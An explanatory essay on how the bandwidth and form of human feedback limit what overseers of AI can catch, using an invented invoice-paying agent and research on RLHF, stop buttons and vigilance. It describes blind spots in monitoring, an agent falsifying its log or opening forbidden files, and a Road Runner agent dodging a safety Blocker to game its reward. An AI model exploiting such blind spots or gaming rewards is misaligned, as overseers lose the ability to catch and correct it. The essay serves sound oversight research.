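# How the Bandwidth and Form of Human Feedback Limit What Overseers of AI Can Catch

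## What is an oversight channel, and what makes one narrow?

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight of AI as a deliberate activity in which someone has the job of monitoring a system's operation and output, and of intervening when the risks call for it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems to reduce risks that technical safeguards cannot remove.

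The overseer seldom sees the system's behaviour directly. She reads a log, a summary or a finished document, and she responds with a click, a score, a sentence or a push on a robot arm. The *oversight channel* has an *observation side*, which brings her a record of the behaviour, and a *response side*, which takes her judgement back to the system. *Bandwidth* is the amount of information the channel can carry per judgement, or per hour of the overseer's time. *Modality* is the form of the signal, such as a button press, a rating or a written comment. Either can make a channel narrow. For instance, a stop button cannot convey that the system's second payment went to the wrong account, however closely the person pressing it was watching.

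Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed 141 papers and similarly distinguished the two directions of communication, each with its own trade-off. A complete record shown to the human is accurate but hard to follow, while a summary is easy to follow but leaves things out. In the other direction, people want to express themselves freely, but the learning system needs input it can turn into an update.

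Good oversight needs both the observation side and the response side of the channel to work. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists four conditions for an effective overseer. She must know what to do and when (epistemic access), which depends largely on the observation side. She must also be able to change something that matters (causal power), which depends largely on the response side. The other two conditions, self-control and fitting intentions, are qualities of the overseer that a better channel does not supply.

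### One turn of the loop

A small invented case will help. Suppose a software agent settles a firm's monthly invoices in 20 steps. Any one step may contain one of five kinds of fault:

- a wrong amount
- a payment to the wrong account
- a skipped check
- the use of a file that the agent had no permission to open
- a false entry in the agent's own log

We assume that at most one step goes wrong in a run, so there are 20 × 5 = 100 ways to fail and one way to succeed. We also assume that the 100 failures are equally likely. Real agents can make several mistakes at once, and some mistakes are much more common than others, but these assumptions make it easy to count the outcomes each signal rules out.

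Oversight of this agent runs in a loop:

1. The agent acts, working through its 20 steps.
2. Some record reaches the overseer. It might be the full log, the closing balance, or a half-page summary that the agent wrote itself.
3. The overseer judges. In the terms that Gaube and colleagues use, she monitors, assesses the risk and decides whether to intervene.
4. A signal returns: she halts the run, rejects the result, corrects an entry or writes a comment.
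5. The signal takes effect, either on this run or on later ones.

Much can go wrong at the third step even when the record is complete. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task with three preconditions: the relevant cue must be available, the overseer must notice it, and she must interpret it correctly. A forged log entry on line 400 is technically available, but the overseer may never read that far.

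The fifth step divides oversight into two kinds. In real-time oversight, the signal changes the output at hand, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient. In systemic oversight, someone studies many cases and then retrains or redesigns the system. One person can do both, for example by overriding a diagnosis and reporting the pattern behind it. The two kinds differ greatly in how soon they need feedback. A comment that arrives a week late can't help recover a misdirected payment, but it is still good for training.

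Metz and colleagues distinguish feedback that the system requests from feedback that people volunteer. When feedback is voluntary, a system may treat silence as agreement, even though silence may equally mean that nobody was looking.

### Noticing, conveying and correcting

Handling a fault well involves three separate tasks. The overseer notices that the closing balance is wrong. She conveys what went wrong, for instance that step 14 paid the wrong account. Then she or the agent corrects the fault by recovering the money and paying the right supplier. The word "feedback" can refer to any of these tasks, but they differ in the abilities they require and in what the channel must carry.

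In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models at OpenAI to do three separate tasks: answer yes or no to whether a summary contained flaws, state a flaw in a written *critique*, and write a better summary. In one example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom. The critique pointed out that the setting was a video game, and the revised summary put the kingdom inside Minecraft.

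The researchers also measured the gap between a model's ability to notice flaws and its ability to report them. A model wrote two answers to the same question, and the researchers chose between them using either the model's own yes-or-no judgement or the severity of the flaws named in its critiques. For summaries, the yes-or-no judgement led to better choices, which suggests that the models detected problems they did not put into words. This gap did not clearly narrow in larger models. Logic puzzles showed the same gap, but addition and reading-comprehension questions showed the reverse. The experiment tested language models rather than human overseers, and the summaries were scored by human judgement, which the researchers considered unreliable. The results still show that the ability to detect a flaw does not guarantee the ability to report it.

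Signals differ in how much of this work they require. An overseer can press a stop button after noticing only that something is wrong. She can demonstrate the task only if she is able to do it, but she doesn't need to have noticed any particular mistake by the agent.

### Bits, entropy and mutual information

*A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) introduced the standard way to measure a channel. The unit is the *bit*, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Identifying one of eight equally likely options takes three such questions, so the choice carries three bits. Each doubling of the number of options adds one more bit.

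Answers are often not equally likely, and a predictable answer carries less information. *Entropy* is the average information in an answer once its probabilities are taken into account. If the possible answers have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

The answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit of information on average if "yes" and "no" are equally likely, but only about 0.47 bits if the answer is "yes" nine times in ten, because the listener could usually have guessed it.

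Entropy measures how varied a signal is, and a signal can vary for reasons that have nothing to do with its subject. *Mutual information* measures how much one thing reveals about another. It is the uncertainty about the first before seeing the second, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y).

In Shannon's example, a line carries 1,000 binary digits a second, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and one in a hundred arrives wrong. The line transmits information at 919 bits a second rather than 990, because the receiver does not know which digits are wrong, and that uncertainty takes 81 bits a second off the original 1,000. When the noise is so heavy that the received digits have no connection with the transmitted ones, half of them are still right by chance, but the line carries no information because the receiver could do as well by tossing a coin.

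In oversight, X is what went wrong in the run and Y is the signal the overseer sends back. If she approves or rejects by flipping a fair coin, each signal has one bit of entropy but no mutual information with the faults, so the system can't learn anything about the faults from it.

The number of bits in a message does not measure its importance. Shannon deliberately set meaning aside because he considered it irrelevant to the engineering problem of communication. A single bit that stops a mistaken transfer can matter more to the firm than a page of comments about formatting.

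### How a signal trains a system

Feedback used to train later runs may cover a whole *trajectory*, the full sequence of states and actions in one run. For the invoice agent, a trajectory is all 20 steps and the state of the accounts at each one. According to *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), people often give feedback on trajectories because this takes fewer interactions than labelling every state and action. But a single verdict on all 20 steps does not show which step led to it.

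A *reward function* scores behaviour. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020), it gives each trajectory a number, higher for behaviour closer to what the person wants. The person usually cannot write this function down, so the system has to infer it from her signals. Metz and colleagues caution that a true reward function may not exist where judgements are subjective or inconsistent.

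A *reward model* is a model that predicts the overseer's judgements and stands in for her during training. It is central to *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the method in three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences between outputs and train a reward model on them. Finally, the language model generates new outputs, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely.

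The arrangement makes human effort go much further, because the reward model can score outputs that no person reads. But the limits of the channel also apply to the reward model. If overseers' choices never distinguish a careful run from one that skipped a check, the reward model cannot learn the difference from the preference data.

Human judgement is only one source of training signal today. Lambert places RLHF alongside instruction tuning, which teaches a model from example answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks whose results a program can check. Human channels therefore matter most where a program can't check the result, or where it checks only the final answer and not how the system reached it.

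### Seven signals

The table sets out seven common signals by what passes between the two parties.

| Signal | What the overseer does | What the system receives |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Halts the system during a run | A command to halt, at a particular moment |
| Approval | Marks an output as good or bad, or gives it a score | One mark or score for that output |
| Comparison | Picks the better of two outputs | The identity of the preferred output |
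| Edit | Changes part of an output | The changed version, to set beside the original |
| Demonstration | Carries out the task herself | An example trajectory |
| Critique | Writes or says what is wrong | A statement in ordinary language |
| Physical guidance | Pushes a robot off its current path | A change of position at one moment |

Edits and physical guidance are both *corrections*, meaning the overseer changes something the system did. In the table, "critique" means a statement of a flaw, as Saunders and colleagues use it, though some research on learning agents uses the word for a bare good-or-bad mark.

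What a system can learn from any of these signals depends on what the overseer could have done instead. Jeon and colleagues call these alternatives the *choice set*. In a comparison the choice set is explicit, since the overseer sees both options. In a demonstration it is implicit, and the system treats the trajectory she showed as a good choice from all possible trajectories. A stop also has an implicit choice set, because she could have let the machine continue. The system can therefore interpret a stop as a preference for what the machine had done so far, followed by standing still, over the run it was about to complete.

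This way of reading signals lets a system learn from even a crude signal, but it relies on the system having guessed the choice set correctly. If the overseer demonstrates a slow route because she did not know of a faster one, a system that assumes she considered both will conclude that she dislikes the faster one. The problem with stops is often more basic because, according to *MAVRL* (2026), they have received little attention as something to learn from, even though they are ubiquitous in practice, for example as safety stops on robots.

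### Slow channels and blind channels

A *slow channel* reveals a little about a fault with each use, so overseers can learn more by using it more. It resembles a group of people who each judge correctly 60 percent of the time whether a run contains a fault. If 101 of them judge the same run and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. If each person were right only 50 percent of the time, the majority of any odd number of them would also be right 50 percent of the time. A *blind channel* is like this second case. It produces the same pattern of signals whether or not the fault is there, so the mutual information between the signals and the fault is zero however often the channel is used. The difference that a blind channel never reveals is its *blind spot*.

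Shannon drew a related distinction for telegraph and telephone lines. Random noise changes a message differently each time, so a receiver can compare repeated copies and recover the original. A fixed distortion changes a message the same way every time, so the receiver can undo it only if no two messages arrive looking the same. If two do, resending the message won't help the receiver tell which one was sent.

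Shannon also proved that careful coding can make errors as rare as one likes at any transmission rate below the channel's capacity, without repeating the message more and more. This suggests that well-chosen questions can considerably speed up a slow oversight channel. The parallel is loose, because the theorem assumes a known pattern of noise and a sender who designs the code, while human overseers tire, misread things and share one another's prejudices.

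An example from Jeon and colleagues illustrates a blind spot. A robot crosses a room that has a rug in it, and a person chooses between two paths that both reach the goal, only one of which crosses the rug. She picks the path that avoids the rug, which shows that she wants the robot to keep off it. Her choice gives no evidence that she cares about reaching the goal, and neither would asking her about the same pair again. A single question comparing a path that reaches the goal with one that stops short would show whether she does.

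Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove a more general version in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*. In their model, a reward function is a weighted sum of features, and each piece of feedback rules out some of the possible weights. In a single environment, even unlimited feedback can leave several different reward functions possible. Feedback from an environment that works differently can distinguish between them. For example, if a robot has only worked on one floor, its owner has had no occasion to show how she wants it to behave on stairs. The proof covers simplified decision problems with error-free feedback, so if anything it overstates how much a human teacher can convey.

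The distinction matters because the two defects need different remedies. More ratings help a slow channel, but a blind one needs a different record, question, signal or test environment. The same channel can also be slow for one fault and blind to another. If the overseer of the invoice agent sees only the closing balance, she may eventually catch a wrong amount, but she can't distinguish a run in which the agent opened a forbidden file from a clean one.

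Blindness is also harder to detect from the ratings themselves. Raters on a slow channel disagree with one another, which is a warning, but raters on a blind one may agree perfectly because they all miss the same thing. Saunders and colleagues raise this worry about their own labellers, whose lapses matter much more if they are systematic than if each person misses flaws independently. Training can make this worse, because a system that earns the same reward with or without the skipped check is not trained to perform it, and training may favour skipping it if that saves time.

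An overseer can also miss an error because she lacks the ability to recognize it. The *capability gap* is the difference in ability between a system and its overseer on the task being judged. If the gap is wide enough, she will approve the run even with the full log on her screen, including the false entry, and so would ten more reviewers with the same training.

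## How much information can each kind of feedback carry?

A "yes" carries at most one bit if the only alternative was "no", but it can carry more if the overseer could have written anything. Jeon and colleagues included this dependence on the available options in a general model called *reward-rational choice*, which covers signals as different as a stop button and a spoken instruction.

### Every signal as a choice

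The model combines the choice set with a rule for how people choose and a *grounding function*, written ψ, which translates each option in the choice set into trajectories. This translation is necessary because a reward function scores trajectories, and most signals are not trajectories. For example, the sentence "pay no supplier twice" has no score of its own, so ψ translates it into the trajectories it permits.

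An infallible overseer would always pick the option that leads to the highest-scoring behaviour. Real overseers slip, so the model makes better options exponentially more likely instead of certain:

P(c | r) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′))).

Here c is the option she picks, r is the reward function, and the sum runs over every option c′ in the choice set. If an option stands for many possible trajectories, the model uses their average reward.

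The number β (beta) measures how reliably she picks better options. If two runs differ by one point of reward, she picks the better one 50 percent of the time when β is 0, 73 percent when β is 1 and 95 percent when β is 3. For any positive β, she is more accurate when the difference in reward is larger. A negative β means she favours the worse option.

Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential rule from the idea that people *satisfice*, or settle for an option that is good enough. Suppose we know only that a person's choices fall short of the best available reward by some average amount. Of the patterns of choice that fit this, the exponential rule has the highest entropy, so it adds no further assumptions. A larger shortfall means a lower β. This justifies the rule as a default, but it is not evidence that human errors take this form. The rule treats errors as random, so no value of β describes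 an overseer who makes the same mistake every time because she never checks which files the agent opened.

People may also be more reliable with one kind of signal than another. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) calibrated β for each kind by giving participants a known reward function, a list of points for stepping on tiles of different colours. Each participant then provided 25 demonstrations under time pressure and 25 comparisons. Knowing the reward function made it possible to measure their errors. Real oversight tasks usually have no answer key, so β has to be guessed or carried over from a task that has one.

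The four signals below show how the model works.

- **Stop.** Halting grounds to the run cut short, and doing nothing grounds to the full run. If the overseer halts the agent, reward functions that score the full run badly become more probable.
- **Comparison.** Each of the two runs simply grounds to itself.
- **Demonstration.** A demonstration also grounds to itself, but the sum in the formula then covers every run she could have performed, so in practice systems approximate it. In the rug example, a choice between two paths to the goal gave no evidence that the person cared about the goal. A demonstrated path does, because she could have stopped short.
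- **Instruction.** The choice set is all the instructions she might have given. Each one grounds to the runs consistent with it, which the model usually treats as equally likely. Jeon and colleagues give the example "Do not go into the water". A robot that never moves obeys this instruction, but a person who wanted it to stay still would have said so. The model discounts the lazy reading because it weighs the chosen sentence against the alternatives.

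The system uses Bayes' theorem to infer a person's reward function from a signal. It multiplies the prior probability of each reward function by the probability that a person with that reward function would have sent the signal, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

### The ceiling on a signal

The mutual information between the signal and the reward function has an upper limit. If the choice set has n options, then

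I(r; c) = H(c) − H(c | r) ≤ log₂ n − H(c | r).

The entropy of the signal, H(c), cannot exceed log₂ n, and reaches it only when all n options are equally likely beforehand. The noise term, H(c | r), measures how unpredictable her choice would still be to someone who knew exactly what she wanted. The information the signal provides also can't exceed the system's initial uncertainty about what she wanted.

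The two limits can be far apart for a demonstration. If there are six ways to carry out each of the invoice agent's 20 steps, one right and five wrong, the overseer can choose from 6²⁰ runs, and the ceiling is about 52 bits. But if the agent is already known to handle 19 of the steps correctly, the demonstration can teach it at most 2.6 bits, all about the remaining step.

The same inequality applies when the unknown is the fault in one run. Suppose the overseer knows that a run went wrong, and all 100 possible faults are equally likely. Naming the step and the kind of fault takes log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. Stopping the agent at the faulty step identifies one of 20 steps, which gives 4.3 bits and leaves the kind of fault unknown. A stop can carry more than one bit, even though the overseer has only two options at each step, because she chooses again at every step. Letting the first 13 steps pass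 also conveys information, provided she was watching.

Most runs contain no fault, which changes the count considerably. If 2 percent of runs are faulty, an error-free yes or no on a whole run carries only 0.14 bits on average. An approval is almost worthless because the system expected it. A rejection is much more informative, but it arrives only once in 50 runs. Richer signals also look less impressive when averaged over all runs, since the overseer can name a fault only when there is one:

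| Error-free signal | Information about which fault, in a faulty run | Average information per run, if 2% are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no on the whole run | 0 bits | 0.14 bits |
| Stop at the faulty step | 4.3 bits | 0.23 bits |
| Name the step and the kind of fault | 6.6 bits | 0.27 bits |

Comparing two well-matched runs avoids the problem of the predictable answer, but the overseer's choice is noisy. Suppose she picks the better run 75 percent of the time. Even if both answers were equally likely beforehand, her choice carries at most 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 bits. She would need at least 35 such comparisons, all perfectly chosen, to supply the 6.6 bits in one named fault.

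### The value of a question before it is asked

A system that asks for feedback can estimate in advance how much it will learn from the answer. Jeon and colleagues use *expected information gain*:

Gain = E[log₂(P(c | r) / Σ P(c | r′) b(r′))].

Here b is the system's current belief, the sum runs over every reward function r′ that the system considers possible, and E is the average over reward functions and answers. The fraction compares how likely an answer is under one reward function with how likely it is when averaged over b. If the two are always equal, the answer can't change b and the gain is zero.

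Suppose the invoice agent gives equal odds to two hypotheses: that the overseer values speed over a routine check, or the check over speed. It shows her a fast run without the check and a slow run with it, and expects her to choose each with probability 50 percent. Under either hypothesis, she gives the matching answer 75 percent of the time. A matching answer provides log₂(0.75/0.5) = 0.58 bits, and a mismatched one provides log₂(0.25/0.5) = −1 bit because it misleads the agent. Weighted by how often each occurs, the average is 0.19 bits, the same as the ceiling above. Jeon and colleagues note that the formula can also account for the person's time, so that a system can choose among kinds of feedback as well as among questions.

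### Bits per hour

An overseer has a limited number of hours, so the time each judgement takes matters as much as the bits it carries. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second, while the senses take in about a billion. For example, a skilled typist produces 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits a second. The estimate counts only differences that matter to the task, such as which key the typist hits, and not whether she holds it for 91 or 92 milliseconds.

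Other activities give similar figures. People pressing the key that matches a flashing light manage about 5 bits a second, and a record-holder in blindfolded Rubik's cube solving took in about 12 while memorizing the cube. People read at 28 to 45 bits a second. According to the paper, many of its figures are reliable only to within a factor of two.

According to Xie and Alanwar's *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), Sauerbrei and Pruszynski object that the estimated limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement. This matters little for ratings and comments, but a push on a robot arm might carry more information than the estimate suggests. Researchers also disagree about whether a new interface could raise the limit. Zheng and Meister predict that a brain implant would communicate at about the same 10 bits a second, because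 thought itself is slow. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) points out that the existing estimates all come from people using their natural bodies and a fixed task interface.

At 10 bits a second, an hour of behaviour amounts to 36,000 bits, but very little of that reaches the invoice agent. If the log of one run has 500 lines of 60 characters, reading it takes 11 to 18 minutes, so the overseer can judge three to five runs an hour. Her yes-or-no verdicts then carry less than one bit an hour in total. Naming the faults would roughly double the information and take almost no extra time, since reading takes up nearly all of the hour.

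Detailed feedback can take only slightly longer to give than a simple choice. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) timed people who compared pairs of long answers to difficult questions. A plain choice took 419 seconds. Marking the passages they liked or disliked and giving reasons as well took 455 seconds, 9 percent longer. The researchers suggest the plain choice was already slow because annotators had to read both answers carefully and work out their preferences.

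Annotators recorded a lot of raw information in the extra 36 seconds. They marked an average of 4.7 disliked passages in each answer and chose about four reasons per passage. There are 3,876 ways to choose four of the 19 reasons available for dislikes, so the reasons for each passage could carry up to about 12 bits, and those for a pair of answers more than 100.

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) reports that labelling specific errors and choosing between outputs both took about six minutes per question. Writing a full answer took about 15 minutes in earlier work that the paper cites, but it also produced far more text.

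Short labels can be much faster to give when there is little to read. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning Agent with EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* (2020), most people who labelled an agent's moves in a game said they would need 1.5 to 3 seconds or more per move to label every move correctly. Written comments fall in between. The annotators in *Help Me Write a Story* (2025) spent a median of 82.3 seconds on each example, and their comments averaged 56.5 characters. The table converts these times into rough upper limits on bits per hour, counting one bit for each two-way choice or character of English.

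| Feedback | Time per judgement | Rough ceiling per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Label on one move in a game | 1.5 to 3 seconds | 1,200 to 2,400 bits |
| Choice between two long answers | 419 seconds | 9 bits |
| The same choice, plus marked passages and reasons | 455 seconds | 900 bits |
| Short comment on a story | 82 seconds | 2,500 bits |

The tasks differ too much for these figures to rank the kinds of feedback. Labeling a game move takes little time because the move is simple, but giving the same label to a 20-step run would take as long as reading the run. The figures do show that comparing long documents takes a very long time for one bit of information.

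Kinds of feedback also differ in how much effort they take. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) compared people who answered questions about which robot behaviour they preferred with another group who physically guided a robot arm. On a standard workload questionnaire, the first group rated the physical demand at 3.8 and the second at 31.7. The study found no evidence that the questions took more mental effort, but each group had only 12 people. For some users, the effort required rules out certain kinds of feedback. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) studied feedback methods for people with paralysis and set a 30-minute limit during testing to prevent extreme fatigue. Participants who could speak or type freely gave between 4 and 226 words, so the amount of detail varied widely within the same kind of feedback.

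### Bits per episode

The training method also limits how much a model can learn from feedback. Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab (2025), in *LoRA Without Regret*, argue that common reinforcement learning methods extract only about one bit from each *episode* (one complete attempt at a task). In supervised learning, where a model learns to reproduce example text, every *token* (a word or part of a word) provides a signal. If an episode is thousands of tokens long, a model therefore absorbs roughly a thousand times less information per token from reinforcement learning than from supervised learning.

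The argument concerns *policy gradient* methods, which make the actions in a successful run more likely. Each update multiplies a direction of change by the *advantage*, a single number for how much better the run scored than expected. The direction is computed from the run without using the reward function, so all of the update's information about the reward function comes through the advantage. If the advantage is rounded to one of B values, it holds at most log₂ B bits, regardless of the length of the run or the size of the model.

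In one experiment, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems. At one bit per attempt, the training run supplied at most about 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. The model learned as well when the researchers trained only about 3 million added parameters as when they trained all of its parameters. We would expect this if the training run supplied little information, but it doesn't prove the one-bit estimate.

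The limit applies to a single reward at the end of an episode. Other algorithms could learn more, for instance by also learning to predict what happens in the environment. An episode can supply much less than one bit. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a pass-or-fail result carries about 0.01 bits on average, and if it never succeeds, it learns nothing. Dwarkesh Patel points out that what a model learns per unit of computing is the number of samples multiplied by the bits in each. For most of training, he argues, reinforcement learning provides few samples per unit of computing and few bits per sample.

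Automatic checks can make up for how little information each one carries by running many times. According to Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on 5.3 million episodes. People would need more than 600,000 hours to provide that many comparisons at 419 seconds each.

RLHF avoids most of this labour, but the reward model's scores cannot contain more information about the overseers' judgements than the overseers supplied. A hundred thousand comparisons, each right 75 percent of the time, carry at most 19,000 bits, less than many emails. That can still be enough to change a model's behaviour substantially, because the model has already learned a great deal from text and the feedback only has to select among behaviours the model can already produce. Twenty well-chosen bits can pick one option out of a million.

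### Raw bits and useful bits

A signal can carry many bits that don't help the system. The comment "step 14 paid the wrong account" has 30 characters, or about 30 bits by the typist's measure, but identifying the fault takes only 6.6. The rest reflects the overseer's choice of words. Similar caution applies to the 100 or more bits in the marked passages. CH-Wang and colleagues found moderate agreement between annotators about which answer was better, but negligible agreement about the exact passages and reasons. They regard this variety as information about the breadth of human preferences, since annotators didn't have to mark every flaw. It could also include slips and passing whims, and the agreement figures alone can't separate the two. They also warn against judging their method by the number of training examples it yields.

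Annotators may agree more when the questions are more concrete. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, they agreed more about each of three defined types of error than about which output they preferred.

One piece of accurate information can be more useful than another that carries more bits. Knowing which of the 20 steps went wrong provides 4.3 bits, while knowing which of the five kinds of fault occurred provides only 2.3. But if the fault was opening a forbidden file, the firm needs to know the kind of fault more urgently, because it then knows to revoke the agent's access. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) therefore treats what information an agent should seek and what it should retain as questions in their own right.

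Questions chosen to be informative can be hard for people to answer. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), a robot chose its questions by how many possible reward functions the answers would rule out. One participant found it "tricky" to understand the questions, and several disliked waiting about 45 seconds for the system to generate each one. A confusing question should score low on expected information gain because people answer it almost at random, but only if the system's model of the person is accurate.

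If that model is wrong, the system can count misinformation as learning. Suppose it assumes that the overseer answers comparisons correctly 95 percent of the time, but the true figure is 75 percent. After one answer to a question whose two possible answers started out equally likely, the system will assign 95 percent probability to the answer it received and calculate that it gained 0.71 bits, although the answer provided only 0.19.

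Jeon and colleagues found a similar risk when they let a simulated person choose between stopping a robot and correcting its path. Her choice was informative because, if she stopped the robot when she could have corrected it, the available corrections were probably bad too. A robot that took this into account learned more from the same feedback. But when she chose at random, a robot that assumed her choice was deliberate drew false conclusions and performed worse.

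## What can a stop button catch?

When the overseer halts the invoice agent at step 14, the agent learns that stopping there was better than carrying on. It does not learn which of the five faults she saw, whether the fault occurred at step 14 or earlier, or what it should have done instead.

Jeon and colleagues model a stop as a choice between the run cut short and the full run, which share every step up to the stop. If each step earns its own reward, the rewards for the shared steps cancel out, and the comparison depends only on what the agent was about to do.

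*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* gives the overseer a larger choice set. She sees the whole planned path and picks the best point to end it, so a stop at step 14 shows that she prefers 14 steps to both 13 and 15. This gives more information, but only if she knows the plan in advance. Someone watching a software agent usually sees what it has already done and presses the button in response.

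### The timing of a stop

*MAVRL* models this backward-looking kind of stop. At each step, the chance that the overseer intervenes depends on the error that has built up so far:

P(stop at step t, if she has not stopped earlier) = 1 − exp(−λEₜ), where Eₜ = Δₜ + ρEₜ₋₁.

Here Δₜ measures how much worse the action at step t was than the best one available, and Eₜ is the accumulated error. The number ρ (rho), between 0 and 1, sets how much of the earlier error still counts at the next step, and λ (lambda) sets how strict she is.

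Suppose the invoice agent makes one mistake, at step 14, and the mistake's size times her strictness equals 1. If past errors never fade (ρ = 1), she has a 63 percent chance of stopping the agent at once and a 23 percent chance of stopping it one step later. In the remaining 14 percent of cases, she stops it later still or never.

If the mistake is equally likely to fall on any of the 20 steps, knowing only that she stopped a faulty run gives us less than 0.1 bits of information about which step was wrong. Knowing when she stopped raises this to about 2.9 bits, compared with 4.3 for an overseer who always stops at the faulty step. If she hesitates more, with only an 18 percent chance of reacting at each step, the timing gives about 1.1 bits, and 22 percent of faulty runs finish before she presses the button.

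Even a well-timed stop doesn't show whether the system made one serious mistake or ten small slips that add up to the same error. The system also has to distinguish stops that judge past steps from stops that compare possible futures. If it mistakes the first kind for the second, it will attribute the error to steps it had not yet taken.

The evidence for the timing model comes from simulations in which a computer generated the stops using the model's own formula. ρ was set to 0.1, so the simulated overseer reacted almost entirely to the latest action. The system learned from stops alone which regions to avoid, but little about what to do elsewhere. These simulations did not test whether people's stops follow the formula.

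### When halting helps

A stop can prevent harm only if four conditions hold. The overseer must be able to see the fault, and it must become visible before the harm occurs. Stopping the AI must prevent the harm or leave it reversible. The overseer must also be able to react faster than events unfold. The invoice agent's five faults vary widely in how well they meet these conditions.

| Fault | Can she see it in time? | What halting achieves |
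|---|---|---|
| Wrong amount | Yes, if the payment appears on her screen before it goes out | Prevents the payment |
| Wrong account | Only if she can check the supplier's details | Prevents the payment, but can't recall money already sent |
| Skipped check | Only if she notices that something is missing | Leaves time to run the check before paying |
| Forbidden file | Usually only after the agent has opened it | Limits further use of the contents |
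| False log entry | Rarely, if the log is her only source | Leaves the false entry in place |

An agent can finish before the overseer reaches even a visible fault. If it completes its 20 steps in two minutes, an overseer who needs 11 to 18 minutes to read the log will still be on the third or fourth step when the last payment goes out. The firm could make the agent wait before each payment, but then the overseer would be approving actions, which is a different signal from a stop button.

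Halting can also cause harm. An agent that stops halfway through a batch of payments may leave only some suppliers paid and the accounts out of balance, and a car that stops abruptly on a motorway is dangerous. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act takes account of this by requiring that overseers of high-risk systems be able, as appropriate, to interrupt them through a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. The Act originally applied this requirement from August 2026 to systems used in listed areas such as hiring, and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

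### Human blocking in Atari games

An early experiment tested whether a person could prevent every serious mistake while an agent learned. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) trained agents on three Atari games and defined certain outcomes as catastrophic, such as the agent's paddle going near the bottom of the screen in Pong. For 4.5 hours, one researcher watched every frame of a slowed-down game. When the agent was about to cause a catastrophe, the researcher blocked the action and substituted a safe one, and the agent received a penalty.

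The researchers then trained a classifier, called the Blocker, to imitate these decisions. It took over for the next 12 to 24 hours, with the game running at full speed. In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents learned to play well without any catastrophes.

It worked less well in Road Runner, where the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level. Agents can score more points by dying at the right moment and repeating part of the level. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the corner and waited for the Coyote to catch it. The scene looked unlike the Blocker's training examples, so the Blocker did not stop it.

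The human labels were also partly at fault. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels for the 20,000 training frames. After retraining, the death rate fell by a factor of 20, to 0.0001 per frame. With no oversight, it was 0.005.

All three games were favourable cases for a stop button, because the researchers chose only "locally avoidable" catastrophes, which an overseer can avert just before they happen. Losing a point in Pong often can't be averted that late, because the decisive error may come hundreds of frames earlier. An overseer who can recognize only imminent danger would press the button too late.

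A comparison group of agents received a large penalty for each catastrophe, but their actions were no longer blocked after the initial period of human oversight. These agents kept causing some catastrophes. In Pong, this happened because agents that had learned to avoid the danger zone sometimes forgot the lesson during further training and tried the zone again. The penalties taught the agents a good deal, but safety still depended on someone or something continuing to block them.

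Saunders and colleagues also worked out how the human time grows:

hours of oversight = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training.

The better an agent behaves, the longer a person must watch to collect the same number of stops. In Pong, each observation took 0.8 seconds, about one in 166 was an attempted catastrophe, and the Blocker needed 120 examples, which comes to 4.4 hours of watching. Once the agent had learned to avoid the danger zone, attempts fell to about one in 100,000 observations, and collecting 120 examples would take 110 days. Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms to explore, would take an estimated year or more.

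Later robotics research has found other uses for interventions. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), one method treats each human takeover as a penalty, so it can learn even when the person then controls the robot poorly. But most such systems still rely on the human operator to watch the robot and decide when to intervene.

### Attention over long watches

People become less reliable when they keep watch for a long time. In experiments published in 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move around a blank clock face in regular steps and to respond when it occasionally made a double jump. They missed roughly 15 percent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and about a quarter in each later half-hour of the two-hour session, even though the jumps were no harder to see.

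Rare faults are also easier to miss. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people searching images for a target missed about 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, but about 30 percent when only one in 100 did. These laboratory tasks are much duller than reviewing an agent's work, so the figures may not apply there. Still, the results suggest that the overseer of the invoice agent, which makes a fault in one run out of 50, will be less alert than someone checking an agent that fails half the time.

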